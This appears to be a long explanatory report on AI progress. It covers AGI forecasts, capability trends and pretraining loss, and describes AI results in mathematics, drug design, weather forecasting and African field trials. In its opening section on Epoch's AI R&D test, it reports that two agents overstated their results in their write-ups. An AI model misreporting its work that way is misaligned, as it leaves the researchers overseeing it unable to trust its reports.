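If AI could do the research that improves AI, progress might speed up sharply and AGI could arrive well before current trends suggest. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a direct test of whether AI can do this research. Epoch chose a recent human-invented method in which a model teaches itself from its own earlier mistakes. Researchers then asked models that had never seen the paper describing it to invent something that worked as well.

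The agents ran experiments costing thousands of dollars in computing time. GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15 per cent of the human method's improvement, and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2 per cent. Both also overstated their results in their write-ups. A laboratory using such agents would need people to check whether each reported discovery was real.

The test covers only one method, and a model that fails to match it could still invent something useful elsewhere. The test is also hard to repeat fairly. Two newer models did better, but they had already been exposed to the method, so their results don't show whether they could have invented it. Each new generation of models will be trained on more recent papers, so Epoch will need new inventions to test it.

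### Easy questions, asked again and again

*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tests whether models get easy things right every time. The researchers, who work at Google, wrote questions that most people can answer in a minute or so, such as how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. They kept a question only if at least one of five strong models from spring 2026 got it wrong. They then wrote close variants of each question and grouped them into families of four. The final exam has 136 families, or 544 questions.

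Eighteen models answered every question six times, without tools. The five best answered correctly on 96 to 98 per cent of single tries. The researchers also calculated how often a model would answer all four questions in a family correctly four times each, which takes 16 correct answers in a row. GPT-6.2 Astra did best, at 92.4 per cent. Fable 5.2 reached 73.7 per cent, and the weakest model 18.6 per cent.

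Astra was right 97.8 per cent of the time overall, usually failing the same few questions on every attempt and consistently getting the rest right. It therefore got 16 attempts in a row right much more often than the 70 per cent (0.978¹⁶) expected if its errors had been random. This consistency makes Astra more predictable, but a user who checks a wrong answer by asking again will usually get the same mistake.

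About 73 per cent of the models' wrong answers came from misreading a picture, often by miscounting objects or misjudging a direction. Giving the models more time to reason helped far less with pictures than with text. Some models also gave the answer to the familiar version of a riddle even though the researchers had changed an important detail.

The exam doesn't show that people are more reliable than the best models. Four people tried each family's original question, and on the questions in the final exam they were right 90.8 per cent of the time. That figure favours people, because the researchers kept only families whose original question at least three of the four had solved. Nobody asked the same person a question four times, so there is no human figure comparable to Astra's 92.4 per cent.

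People did worst on logic and arithmetic and best on pictures, while the reverse was true of models. By Hassabis's definition, a machine that can't reliably count the mugs in a picture isn't yet AGI, because it lacks a human ability. An employer might not care if the work doesn't involve counting things in pictures, or if someone else can do the counting cheaply.

### How forecasters arrive at a date

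Surveys of researchers are the oldest method still in regular use. In autumn 2023, Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 people who had published at leading AI conferences for *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024). Each person gave several probabilities for different years. Grace's team fitted a curve to each person's answers, averaged the curves and found the year when the average reached 50 per cent. Surveys like this reach many experts, but people who are very good at building AI may be poor at forecasting it, and they lose nothing by guessing badly.

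For its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, the Forecasting Research Institute instead regularly surveys the same few hundred experts, including computer scientists, economists and AI company staff. Some of the questions can be checked within a year or two, so the institute can find out who forecasts well. One long-range question covers a "rapid" scenario, close to what company leaders predict for 2030.

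Metaculus is a public forecasting website where anyone can give a date and change it at any time. Its best-known AGI question requires a single system that can pass for a person in a long conversation, answer difficult exam questions, write programs and assemble a model car from instructions. A forecaster who expects highly capable software in 2028 might still answer 2033 because they think assembling the car will take longer to achieve.

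The AI Futures Project builds models of how AI might speed up its own development. Its scenario *AI 2027*, published in April 2025, had AI overtake the best human programmers in 2027, but by the end of 2025 the group had moved its estimate several years later. Thomas Kwa of METR later built a simpler version of the group's model with eight parameters. A simpler model makes it easier to see which assumption produces the date, but it isn't necessarily more accurate.

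Individual forecasters still matter because they explain their reasoning. Earlier in 2026, Dwarkesh Patel would have put superintelligence most of a decade away. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (November 2026), he expects AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years. A major reason is how quickly AI has advanced in mathematics.

Two weeks later, in *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, a debate on Patel's podcast, the researcher Ege Erdil gave about a 20 per cent chance that an intelligence explosion would produce AI better than any human expert before 2029.

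| Forecast | Event | Estimate | When made |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grace and colleagues | Machines can do every task better and more cheaply than people | Even chance by 2047 | Autumn 2023 |
| Grace and colleagues | Machines can do every occupation better and more cheaply than people | Even chance by 2116 | Autumn 2023 |
| Forecasting Research Institute | The "rapid" scenario comes closest to the world of 2030 | About 23 per cent | 2025 |
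| Metaculus | One system passes the four tests | About 2033 | Late 2025 |
| AI Futures Project | AI can do all of the programming at an AI company | Around the early 2030s | End of 2025 |
| Kwa | AI does 99 per cent of AI research and development | About 2032 | February 2026 |
| Patel | AI matches the best experts in every field | By 2030 | November 2026 |
| Erdil | Full automation of work | Even chance by 2040 | November 2026 |

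Only Patel and Erdil made their estimates after AI's mathematical breakthroughs in autumn 2026. Many of the other forecasters would probably give earlier dates now, as Hassabis did in October.

Patel and Erdil disagree partly about facts. Answers in mathematics are quick to check, as Hassabis noted at Davos, but testing an idea for training AI means running an experiment, which takes computing power and time. If such experiments are the main limit on AI research, it may not speed up as mathematics did. Epoch's test of invention slightly supports Erdil, but the models it tested fairly were a generation old when Patel changed his mind.

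Patel and Erdil are also forecasting different things. Full automation of work would require machines that can repair a roof or bathe a patient, and AI could match the best experts in every field years before such machines exist. Both dates could therefore be right.

### Tasks and occupations

The two dates from Grace and colleagues are 69 years apart, although the questions seem nearly the same. The first question was when machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, without help, and the second was when they could do so for every occupation. An occupation is made up of tasks, so a machine that could do every task could do every occupation too, and the second date should be no later than the first.

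The researchers also told people to consider what would be feasible, not whether anyone would adopt it, so laws and customs shouldn't explain the gap. The more likely explanation is that the questions brought different things to mind. Before giving a date for all occupations, people considered particular jobs, such as surgeon and truck driver, and named one they thought would be among the last to be automated. Someone who has just pictured a surgeon will probably give a later date than someone who has pictured a list of tasks.

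A smaller change of wording also affected the answers. Grace and colleagues asked some people for the year in which the chance would reach 50 per cent, and others for the chance within a given number of years. The second form led to later dates. The dates also moved between the 2022 survey and the next one, a year later, by 13 years closer for all tasks and 48 years closer for all occupations. People learned a lot about AI in that year, which included the release of ChatGPT, but hardly enough to justify a 48-year change.

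Dates from surveys like these are therefore rough, and two of them may differ only because the questions were worded differently. When the answers to an unchanged question move to earlier dates, that is better evidence that expectations have changed, because the wording can't explain the difference.

Ethan Mollick, who studies AI at the Wharton School, defines AGI more narrowly in *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI* (2026), as an AI that matches most human experts across most of the mental work people do on computers. After trying Fable 5.2, he judged it "almost" AGI by that standard. He also noted that his definition leaves out most actual jobs, where using a computer is only one of many tasks. AGI by 2031 is likely on Mollick's definition, because a model had already almost met it in 2026, but the evidence is much less clear on the Metaculus definition, which includes a robot.

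### Extending a trend

METR times skilled people on a set of software tasks, then finds the task length at which an AI agent succeeds half the time. Claude Opus 4.5 had a 50 per cent "time horizon" of 4 hours and 50 minutes, a result the METR researcher David Rein discusses in a podcast interview, AXRP's *47* (2026). The figure doesn't mean that the agent can work for that long, and it may finish such a task in minutes.

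Forecasts of when the horizon will reach a working month, about 167 hours, depend heavily on which past period they extend. Starting from Opus 4.5 in November 2025, the horizon would have to grow nearly 35-fold, which is a little over five doublings. At METR's first estimate of one doubling about every seven months, it would get there in late 2028. At the pace of 2024 and 2025, when doubling took closer to four months, it would get there in the summer of 2027.

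*Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (Epoch, 2026) fitted eight kinds of curve to four measures of AI ability and checked how well each curve predicted later results. Progress had sped up on three of the measures, and models trained to reason step by step had improved two to three times as fast as others. But several different curves fitted each measure about equally well, so the data couldn't determine the rate of growth.

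The three measures that sped up mostly involve programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answer and developers can train models on the result. Progress on work that is harder to check may not have sped up as much. This is an important limit on any forecast of AGI, because a general system needs many skills that are hard to check, such as judging whether a plan is sensible.

The measurements have become less certain. METR (2026) reported that its figure for GPT-5.6 Sol depended heavily on how it chose to handle the results. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) wrote in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities most relevant to AI research were also getting harder to measure. A test needs tasks that models sometimes fail, and as models improve, such tasks take people longer to write and check.

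### OpenAI's pretraining record

In November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published a different kind of trend in *Perplexity and Intelligence*. It covers pretraining, the first stage, in which a model learns to predict the next token, a word or piece of a word. The loss measures how badly it predicts text that it has not seen:

L = −(1/N) × [log p(x₁) + log p(x₂) + … + log p(x_N)]

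N is the number of tokens in the text, and p(x₁) is the probability the model gave to the text's first token. Perplexity is e to the power L. If a model always gives the correct token a probability of one in four, its perplexity is 4, as if it were choosing at random among four tokens. OpenAI used a sample of its own code for the measurement, so rivals' models had probably not seen it either.

*Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026), an analysis for METR, reports that the pretraining loss of OpenAI's models fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026. Since February 2026 it has fallen by about 0.156 a year, seven times as fast. Perplexity is therefore falling by about 14 per cent a year, compared with 2 per cent before.

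This matters to forecasts because many people had thought pretraining would no longer bring progress. At the end of 2024, Willison (2024) linked to an article that said the dominant view had become that model scaling was dead and developers would get further by letting models think for longer. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, took OpenAI's data as evidence against that view.

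The sceptics were partly right, though, because pretraining at OpenAI had stalled. Mowshowitz observes in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) that, in OpenAI's record, GPT-5.2 has nearly the same loss as GPT-4, a model almost three years older. But the sceptics wrongly expected AI as a whole to stall too, when most of the progress in those years came from later stages of training.

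The loss does not measure those later stages at all. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) reports that GPT-4o and o3, two earlier OpenAI models, had roughly the same loss but capability scores of 127 and 149. Much of the gain came from reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and developers reward success. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) presents Anthropic's own curve, which also falls over time, and calls loss an excellent research tool with drawbacks as a basis for limits on AI.

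Some people doubt that the sudden change of slope is a good guide to the future. Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, worried that it came from the way OpenAI took the measurements. Mowshowitz thinks this unlikely but notes that OpenAI used only a small sample of text. OpenAI also changed how it splits text into tokens when it released GPT-4o. If it did not correct for this, the earlier decline could look flatter than it was, and the factor of seven would be too high.

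LessWrong user gw (2026) gives a more ordinary explanation in *gw's Shortform*. OpenAI had struggled for two years to scale up pretraining, and Brockman described a model from around March 2026 as two years of research coming to fruition at once. On this account, OpenAI fixed its problems and then applied the delayed improvements together, so the loss would fall quickly for a while and then return to roughly its old pace of decline.

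The two explanations lead to different predictions, so the next few models should help decide between them. If AI itself is speeding up the research, the steep decline should continue through 2027, when Pachocki thinks an avalanche of new training methods could begin. If OpenAI was only catching up, the decline should slow. Nine months of data from one company aren't enough to settle the question, so forecasters shouldn't extend the steep part of the line to 2031.

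### Optimists' dates that have come due

AI researchers have been too optimistic since the field began. In 1958 Herbert Simon and Allen Newell predicted that within ten years a computer would be world chess champion and would discover and prove an important new theorem. A computer first beat the reigning chess champion in a match in 1997, 29 years after their deadline. In 1965 Simon wrote that within twenty years machines would be able to do "any work a man can do". Marvin Minsky, another founder of the field, wrote in 1967 that the problem of creating artificial intelligence would be substantially solved within a generation.

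Simon and Minsky had seen programs prove theorems in logic and solve puzzles, and they assumed the same methods would work on larger problems. The methods failed there because the number of possibilities grew too fast. Forecasters in 2026 can extrapolate from several years of measurements, which Simon couldn't do. But they can make a similar mistake if they assume that success in closed fields where answers can be checked will carry over to the rest of life.

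A standard joke is that AGI is always twenty years away. In *How We're Predicting AI – or Failing To* (2012), Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala examined 95 old predictions and found some truth in the joke, since more than a third put AGI 15 to 25 years away. If that pattern still held, the expected year would get one year later every year. Recently it has mostly gotten earlier instead, as in the surveys by Grace and colleagues.

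Famous recent forecasts have a poor record too. By September 2026, AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) had settled five of the 11 forecasts it follows. Only one had come true, the forecast that AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. The four failures included Elon Musk's prediction of AI smarter than any human by the end of 2025. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, had expected AI to make radiologists obsolete by 2021.

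The other two failed predictions were closer to being right. Amodei had predicted that AI would write 90 per cent of code by 2025, and Altman that agents would join the workforce that year. By January 2026 some of Anthropic's engineers had stopped writing code themselves, so Amodei was right about the direction of change but predicted it too early and too broadly. The website tracks the "loudest" predictions, and people often get attention by making extreme claims, so its 20 per cent success rate doesn't show how accurate forecasts are in general.

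Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared several groups' forecasts with 18 months of actual progress and reached nearly the opposite result. The general public and superforecasters (people with an excellent record of predicting world events) had underestimated AI progress the most. AI experts had underestimated it by less. Company leaders were mostly the only group that had been too optimistic, and only slightly. Todd's own forecasts from March 2025 were also too slow.

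Todd suggests reading a leader's "six months" as 6 to 18 months, which means multiplying the forecast by one to three. The same rule turns Amodei's one to three years from February 2026 into a range from early 2027 to early 2035, and Hassabis's two to three years from October 2026 into late 2028 to late 2035. The end of 2031 falls near the middle of both ranges. However, Todd's rule comes from short forecasts about narrower abilities, and it could fail badly for something as large and ill-defined as AGI.

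### Sceptics' dates that have come due

Sceptics have made large errors in the other direction. In 1997, after Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov at chess, the astrophysicist Piet Hut told the New York Times that it might take a hundred years or more for a computer to beat people at Go. DeepMind's AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players, 19 years later.

In a 2022 tournament run by the Forecasting Research Institute, superforecasters gave AI a 2.3 per cent chance of winning Olympiad gold by 2025, and AI specialists gave it 8.6 per cent. AI won gold in July 2025. A single miss could be bad luck, but superforecasters also underestimated the speed of progress in Todd's comparison, which makes a shared bias the more likely explanation. They usually do well by assuming that things will change slowly, which is sensible in politics but not in a field that is changing quickly.

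In a 2022 interview with the podcaster Lex Fridman, LeCun said that even a "GPT-5000" would never learn from text that pushing a table also moves the object on it. Chatbots answered such questions correctly within about a year. His prediction was about exactly that kind of question, though he could say that the chatbots had only learned to talk about tables.

Optimists have mostly been wrong about jobs and general intelligence, and sceptics about particular tasks. Hinton was right that AI would become good at reading scans, but radiologists also talk to patients, advise other doctors and take responsibility for the diagnosis, and hospitals kept hiring them. Hut and LeCun each named a task that a program could practise or learn from examples, and programs have often mastered such tasks much sooner than expected. Based on both records, the next gain in test scores is likely to come sooner than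 predicted, and the next change in employment later.

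## Which problems AI has solved so far

In the second half of 2026, AI systems settled several of the most famous questions in mathematics. They have had much less proven success in medicine, and only a few controlled studies have measured whether AI improves the lives of people in poorer countries. One reason for the difference is that a computer can check a proof in a day, but a drug needs years of trials in patients. Researchers also have to test pupils to find out whether a chatbot helps them learn.

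| Problem | How people check the solution | How far AI has got |
|---|---|---|
| The Riemann hypothesis | A program checks every step of the proof | Answer |
| Whether the equations of fluid flow can break down | A program checks every step of the proof | Answer |
| Scarring of the lungs | A trial in 71 patients | A promising candidate for an answer |
| Psoriasis | Large trials in patients | An answer that worked in late-stage trials |
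| Weather forecasting | Comparison with the weather that follows | A product in daily use |
| Weak English in Nigerian secondary schools | A randomised trial | A measured outcome after six weeks |

### The wave in mathematics

In spring 2025, Javier Gómez-Serrano and his colleagues tried AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system, on 67 mathematical problems. It slightly improved on the best known solution to 23 of them, matched it on 36 and fell short on the other eight, according to Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026). Gómez-Serrano thought an expert could have found any one of the improvements in a few months.

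Sixteen months later, OpenAI solved the Navier–Stokes problem. Scientific American's *OpenAI claims blockbuster math breakthrough amid swirl of controversy* points out that this was only the second of the seven Millennium Prize problems, each worth $1 million, to be solved. The Navier–Stokes equations describe how the flow of a fluid at every point determines its flow a moment later. Mathematicians wanted to know whether the equations can make a smooth flow "blow up", or reach infinite speed in a finite time.

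The problem allows an outside force, such as a propeller's, to act on the fluid. Quanta Magazine explains that this force must also be smooth, because a jagged enough force could cause blow-up by itself. OpenAI's computer-checked proof, which about 10,000 agents found in 88 hours, shows that blow-up can happen under a smooth force. The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster says OpenAI took up the method after hearing of unpublished work by him and Levent Alpöge of Anthropic. OpenAI denies having seen that work. In November, Buckmaster and Alpöge used AI to prove a stronger result, that the fluid can blow up with no outside force.

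Real water can't reach an infinite speed, so these proofs show that the equations stop describing a real fluid in some extreme situations. Engineers who use the equations to design pumps or aircraft probably won't notice a difference.

On the same day, 20 November, Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had made with Anthropic's Claude. The hypothesis dates from 1859 and is about the zeta function:

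ζ(s) = 1 + 1/2ˢ + 1/3ˢ + 1/4ˢ + …

s is a complex number, which has a real part and an imaginary part. The sum has a finite value only when the real part is greater than 1, but Riemann extended the function to almost every other value of s. The function equals zero at the negative even numbers, and mathematicians understand these zeros well. The hypothesis is that at every other zero the real part of s is ½.

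These zeros control how the prime numbers are spread out. If the hypothesis is true, a smooth formula for the number of primes below x is never wrong by more than about √x × ln(x) / (8π). There are about 37.6 billion primes below a trillion, and the formula would miss that number by at most 1.1 million, or 0.003 per cent.

Claude made partial progress on the Riemann hypothesis in August. Anthropic's *Learning more about Claude's mathematical capabilities* (2026) describes how a staff member asked a research version of Claude to attempt the problem. It failed, but it raised the proven minimum share of zeros that obey the hypothesis from 41.6 per cent to 67.2 per cent.

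Within days, Anthropic and then OpenAI also released proofs of VP ≠ VNP, which computer scientists had regarded since the 1970s as a warm-up for the question of whether every problem with an easily checked answer is also easy to solve. Herbst (2026) reports in *167 Years, Then a Week* that the two proofs came hours apart.

### Checking 17 million lines

Alpöge did not write a paper. He released about 17 million lines of code in Lean, a programming language for stating mathematical arguments so precisely that a computer can check every step. Volunteers certified the proof within a day, and the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) sets out the four things they checked:

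1. The formal statement really is the Riemann hypothesis. It was already in Mathlib, Lean's shared library of mathematics, where experts had examined it.
2. The code compiles without errors. Dozens of people ran it and got the same result.
3. The code proves that statement and not a similar one. Two independent tools compared them and found an exact match.
4. The proof is valid. Several checking programs by different people accepted it, including two that come with their own proof that they cannot accept a false one.

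The third check matters because a proof can pass a program's checks and still prove the wrong theorem. The volunteers also ran the checkers on an exported copy of the proof, so that any malicious code hidden in the original could not interfere.

The checks show that the hypothesis is true but don't explain why. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) reports that Alpöge said written versions ran to more than 250,000 pages. Reading that many pages at 50 a day would take almost 14 years.

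### The October release

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI released solutions to hundreds of open problems. According to *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026), OpenAI had given its model about 4,000 major problems and reported results on 372, or 9 per cent. It described 63 per cent of those as fully solved, and the model had solved special cases of another 27 per cent. Each result took an average of about three hours of ordinary computing, and Leech and his colleagues very roughly estimate the cost at $100 to $1,000 per result.

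One problem in the *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026) is to find the fewest colours needed to colour every point of an endless flat sheet so that no two points exactly one centimetre apart have the same colour. Mathematicians already knew that seven are enough and that four are too few. The new result is that five are also too few, so the answer is six or seven.

These results are less certain than the proof of the Riemann hypothesis. Only 42 per cent came with a complete Lean proof, and four days after the release nobody had confirmed that the formal statements matched the original problems. OpenAI had already repaired 14 proofs, which Leech and colleagues consider normal in research mathematics. It had also withdrawn three out of 372, which is under 1 per cent, though people had had little time to look for errors.

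The October results also needed much less human help. Torres cites a Quanta report that most of them came from a single prompt, whereas Alpöge had guided Claude through months of repeated attempts. An expert was still important for the hardest problem, but hundreds of lesser ones needed little more than someone to pose them.

### Counting the famous problems

A company that releases hundreds of results may have picked problems that suit its model. *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (2026), by the LessWrong user djbinder, avoids this bias by starting from a list of problems and ranking them by how often mathematical papers mention them. Of the 100 most-discussed problems, 32 had been resolved in the previous six months, more than in all the years from 1992 to 2025 combined, when no single year had more than four.

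This is good evidence that AI can solve problems mathematicians care about. It is weaker evidence of how difficult those problems are, because papers may mention a problem often just because it has a memorable name or connects to many fields. It also doesn't take usefulness into account.

AI systems relied on counterexamples no more than people did, although some sceptics thought AI was mainly good at finding them. To look for a counterexample to Goldbach's conjecture, for instance, a computer could check even numbers above 2 for one that is not the sum of two primes, but a proof would have to cover every even number above 2. Among the top 300 problems, djbinder found that counterexamples made up about a fifth of AI's results, compared with a quarter of human results over the past decade. Leech and colleagues found nearly the same share, 21 per cent, in the October release.

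Some of their proofs do build closely on human ideas. The mathematician Roman Sauer had a favourite trick, which replaces one kind of geometric object with another from a distant field. In Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026), he writes that the trick and two related papers turned up in OpenAI's solutions to two completely different problems. Sauer called the solutions "deeply creative". The model had found new uses for an existing trick, as human researchers often do.

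### Solving and understanding

*A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* (Tao, 2026) presents a declaration that Tao and 24 other winners of the Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics, signed in September. They accept that AI can solve major problems, but object that solving problems is "only a tool and proxy" for understanding. When a person solved a famous problem, the solution was a sure sign of a new insight, which others then spent years simplifying until students could learn it. If AI companies produce solutions faster than anyone can absorb them, mathematicians may not gain the insight that used to come with a solution.

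The Riemann proof, which came two months later, fits this description well, since everyone can rely on it even though nobody yet understands it as a whole.

Timothy Nguyen, a mathematician at Google DeepMind, replied that mathematicians already rely on results they do not fully understand. The classification of finite simple groups, for example, is spread over thousands of pages that no one person can fully absorb. M. Levent Doğan, a researcher in Munich, agreed with the medallists about understanding but pointed out that universities have long judged mathematicians by how many papers they publish. Both replies are in Proofs and Prompts' *Two responses to “A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics”* (2026).

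This dispute matters to whether AI can solve humanity's problems because mathematics usually becomes useful only after people understand it well enough to apply it. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson knew of no direct practical use for any of the October results. One of them is a faster method for the Fourier transform, a calculation that phones and medical scanners perform constantly. Even on a billion numbers, the method would in theory save far less than one step in a billion. But in *The Mathocalypse*, Aaronson (2026) has no doubt that some of the 372 papers would lead to practical uses if people understood the ideas or AI systems learned to apply them.

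The proof of the Riemann hypothesis does not break the encryption that protects bank transfers, although that encryption uses prime numbers. Herbst explains that the proof describes how primes are spread out in general, while a thief would need to find two particular primes.

### AI-designed drugs

A drug candidate is only a possible treatment until trials show that it works. Phase 1 trials mainly test whether the drug is safe, usually in a few dozen people. In phase 2, researchers look for signs that it works and for the right dose. Phase 3 trials compare it with a placebo or an existing treatment in hundreds or thousands of patients. A regulator then decides whether doctors may prescribe it.

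*How successful are AI-discovered drugs in clinical trials?* (Jayatunga, Ayers and colleagues, 2024) found that 21 of the 24 AI-discovered drugs that had finished phase 1 trials had succeeded, or 88 per cent, compared with 40 to 65 per cent for drugs in general. Of the ten that had finished phase 2, four had succeeded, which is about the usual rate.

These numbers suggest that AI is good at designing molecules that the body tolerates, but they show no advantage yet in choosing molecules that treat disease. Ten drugs are too few to be sure, because with four successes the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 12 to 74 per cent.

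Rentosertib is the clearest case of a drug that exists because of AI. It treats idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a disease that scars the lungs and makes breathing steadily harder. Insilico Medicine used AI both to choose the protein to target and to design the molecule. *A generative AI-discovered TNIK inhibitor for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis* (Xu, Ren et al., 2025) reports a phase 2 trial with 71 patients in China, who took one of three doses or a placebo for 12 weeks.

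The researchers measured how much air each patient could force out in one breath. In the 18 patients on the highest dose, this rose by 98 millilitres on average, while in the 17 on the placebo it fell by 20. An improvement is encouraging in a disease that normally gets worse. But the groups were small, and the uncertainty ranges around the two averages overlapped. The trial's main purpose was to test safety, and some patients stopped taking the drug because of liver problems or diarrhoea. A larger and longer trial is needed to show whether the benefit is real.

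Zasocitinib, a pill for psoriasis, has got further. Nimbus and Schrödinger designed it with computer simulations of how molecules bind to a protein, together with machine learning, and the Japanese company Takeda then bought it. In a phase 2 trial with 259 patients, psoriasis improved by at least three quarters within 12 weeks in 68 per cent of those on one of the higher doses, compared with 6 per cent of those on the placebo. In December 2025, Takeda announced that two phase 3 trials had succeeded and that it was preparing to apply for approval.

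Whether zasocitinib counts as an AI-designed drug depends on how much of the credit goes to physics simulation. Researchers already knew which protein to target, because American doctors had been able to prescribe another pill against it since 2022. The computer contributed a better molecule for a known purpose, which could still help many patients.

Other candidates have failed. The company Recursion used AI to analyse images of cells and picked out an existing compound, REC-994, to treat a disease of the brain's blood vessels. Early scans from a phase 2 trial with 62 patients looked promising, but longer follow-up did not confirm the effect, and Recursion dropped the drug in May 2025.

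DeepMind spun off Isomorphic Labs, Hassabis's drug company, in 2021 to develop medicines using AlphaFold and similar tools. The company has raised about $2.7 billion from outside investors, 澎湃新闻 reports. Isomorphic says that on the hardest cases its newest system predicts how a drug and a protein fit together more than twice as accurately as AlphaFold 3. But in October 2026 its drug candidates, for cancer and immune diseases, were still in laboratory studies and had not entered trials.

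In January 2025, Hassabis said he hoped to have AI-designed drugs in trials by the end of that year. The first trial is now planned for the end of 2026, about a year later. Trials usually take at least six years in all, so even if everything goes well, Isomorphic's first drug will probably reach pharmacies after 2031.

### Weather forecasts and new materials

Weather forecasting is the scientific field in which AI has most clearly become a working product. Traditional forecasts use a supercomputer to solve the equations of the atmosphere. *Probabilistic weather forecasting with machine learning* (Price, Sanchez-Gonzalez and colleagues, 2024) describes GenCast, a DeepMind model trained instead on four decades of past weather. The paper compares GenCast's forecasts for 2019, a year not included in its training data, with those of the leading system of the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather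 Forecasts.

Researchers compared GenCast, an AI weather model, with the traditional model run by the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts. GenCast was more accurate on 97 per cent of the 1,320 combinations of quantity, height and time ahead that they tested, such as temperature near the ground in five days. It produced a 15-day forecast in eight minutes on one chip. In February 2025 the centre began running its own AI model every day alongside the traditional one.

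Traditional weather models still do better than AI in some of the cases that matter most. *Numerical models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes* (Zhang, Fischer and colleagues, 2025) found that leading AI models were worse at predicting record heat, cold and wind. AI models learn from past weather, and a new record is by definition more extreme than anything in that data. AI has also not replaced the traditional models, because scientists use them to help produce the historical data that AI models learn from.

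In 2025 the Indian government sent about 38 million farmers forecasts of the monsoon's arrival that were made partly with AI. Few AI products based on science have reached so many poor people. The benefit to farmers would be better harvests or fewer wasted seeds, which are harder to measure than the number of messages sent.

A celebrated result in materials science did not hold up. *An autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis of novel materials* (Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues, 2023) described a robotic laboratory in California that chose recipes, mixed and heated powders, and analysed the products. The paper reported that in 17 days the laboratory made 41 of the 58 new compounds it attempted.

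*Challenges in High-Throughput Inorganic Materials Prediction and Autonomous Synthesis* (Leeman, Liu and colleagues, 2024) re-examined the data and concluded that the laboratory had not discovered any new materials. About two thirds of the claimed successes were probably known compounds. The prediction software had assumed that different metal atoms would sit in a regular pattern, but in the real powders they were probably mixed at random, and the mixed versions were not new. The robots had worked as designed, but the software that identified the products was not reliable enough, and people took months to find the mistake.

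### Trials in schools, clinics and small businesses

The best way to find out whether AI improves people's lives is to give it to a randomly chosen group and compare them with people who didn't get it. Researchers have done this in Africa for schooling, health care and income.

De Simone, Tiberti and colleagues (2025), in *From Chalkboards to Chatbots*, tested a chatbot in secondary schools in Benin City, Nigeria. For six weeks, pupils practised English with Microsoft's Copilot in after-school sessions while a teacher guided them. On a final test of English, digital skills and knowledge of AI, pupils with a place on the programme scored 0.31 standard deviations higher than pupils without one, enough to move an average pupil from the 50th to about the 62nd percentile. In English alone, the gain was 0.23 standard deviations.

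This is a large effect for six weeks, but it isn't clear how much of it came from the chatbot. The comparison group had no after-school sessions, so the gain also includes the effects of extra study time and the teacher's attention. To separate these effects from the chatbot's, researchers would have to give a second group the same sessions without AI.

A chatbot can also make pupils learn less. *Generative AI Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024) reports an experiment in which nearly a thousand secondary school pupils in Turkey practised mathematics with one of two versions of GPT-4, or with neither. Pupils with the ordinary version solved 48 per cent more practice problems than pupils with neither, but scored 17 per cent lower than them on a later exam taken without it. Many had simply asked for the answers. The other version, which gave hints that teachers had prepared,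 largely removed the harm but did not raise exam scores.

In Kenya, OpenAI and the clinic chain Penda Health tested a program that reads a clinician's notes during a visit and warns of possible mistakes. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) compared clinicians who had the program with clinicians who did not, across 39,849 visits at 15 clinics. Doctors who reviewed a sample of the records found that clinicians with the program made 16 per cent fewer diagnostic errors and 13 per cent fewer treatment errors.

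The program clearly improved the care, but it is unclear whether it improved the patients' health. Afterwards, 3.8 per cent of patients in the AI group said they were not feeling better, compared with 4.3 per cent in the other group, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Most people who visit a clinic recover anyway, so a study needs a great many patients to detect an effect on health.

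The evidence on income is weaker still. For *The Uneven Impact of Generative AI on Entrepreneurial Performance* (2024), Otis, Clarke and colleagues gave some of 640 small-business owners in Kenya an AI adviser they could message on their phones. On average, it made no difference to their revenue or profits. Owners who had been doing well before the study did about 15 per cent better with the adviser, while those who had been struggling did about 8 per cent worse. The researchers suggest that the struggling owners asked for help with harder problems. A tool with these effects would widen the gap between richer and poorer owners.

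These studies used AI models from 2023 to 2025, and newer models might do better. But a better model would not necessarily have helped the Turkish pupils, who learned less because the chatbot could already do their work for them.

### What the solved problems have in common

As Hassabis expected at Davos, AI has achieved the most where a computer can quickly check an attempt. A system can then try thousands of approaches and keep those that pass. The same pattern appears in drug development, where AI seems to have helped most with designing molecules, which chemists can test in a laboratory, and least with predicting how a molecule will affect a patient.

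*An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Williams, 2026) raises the possibility that the skill behind the Riemann proof does not extend far beyond mathematics and programming. If so, AI could solve the hardest problems in mathematics and still struggle to plan a wedding. The evidence from drugs fits this explanation, but it also fits a simple delay, because any drug that a 2026 model designs will spend years in trials.

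AI can fail to solve a problem even when a solution would be easy to check. OpenAI's model failed on about nine in ten of the problems it received in October, although a computer could in principle have checked a proof of any of them.

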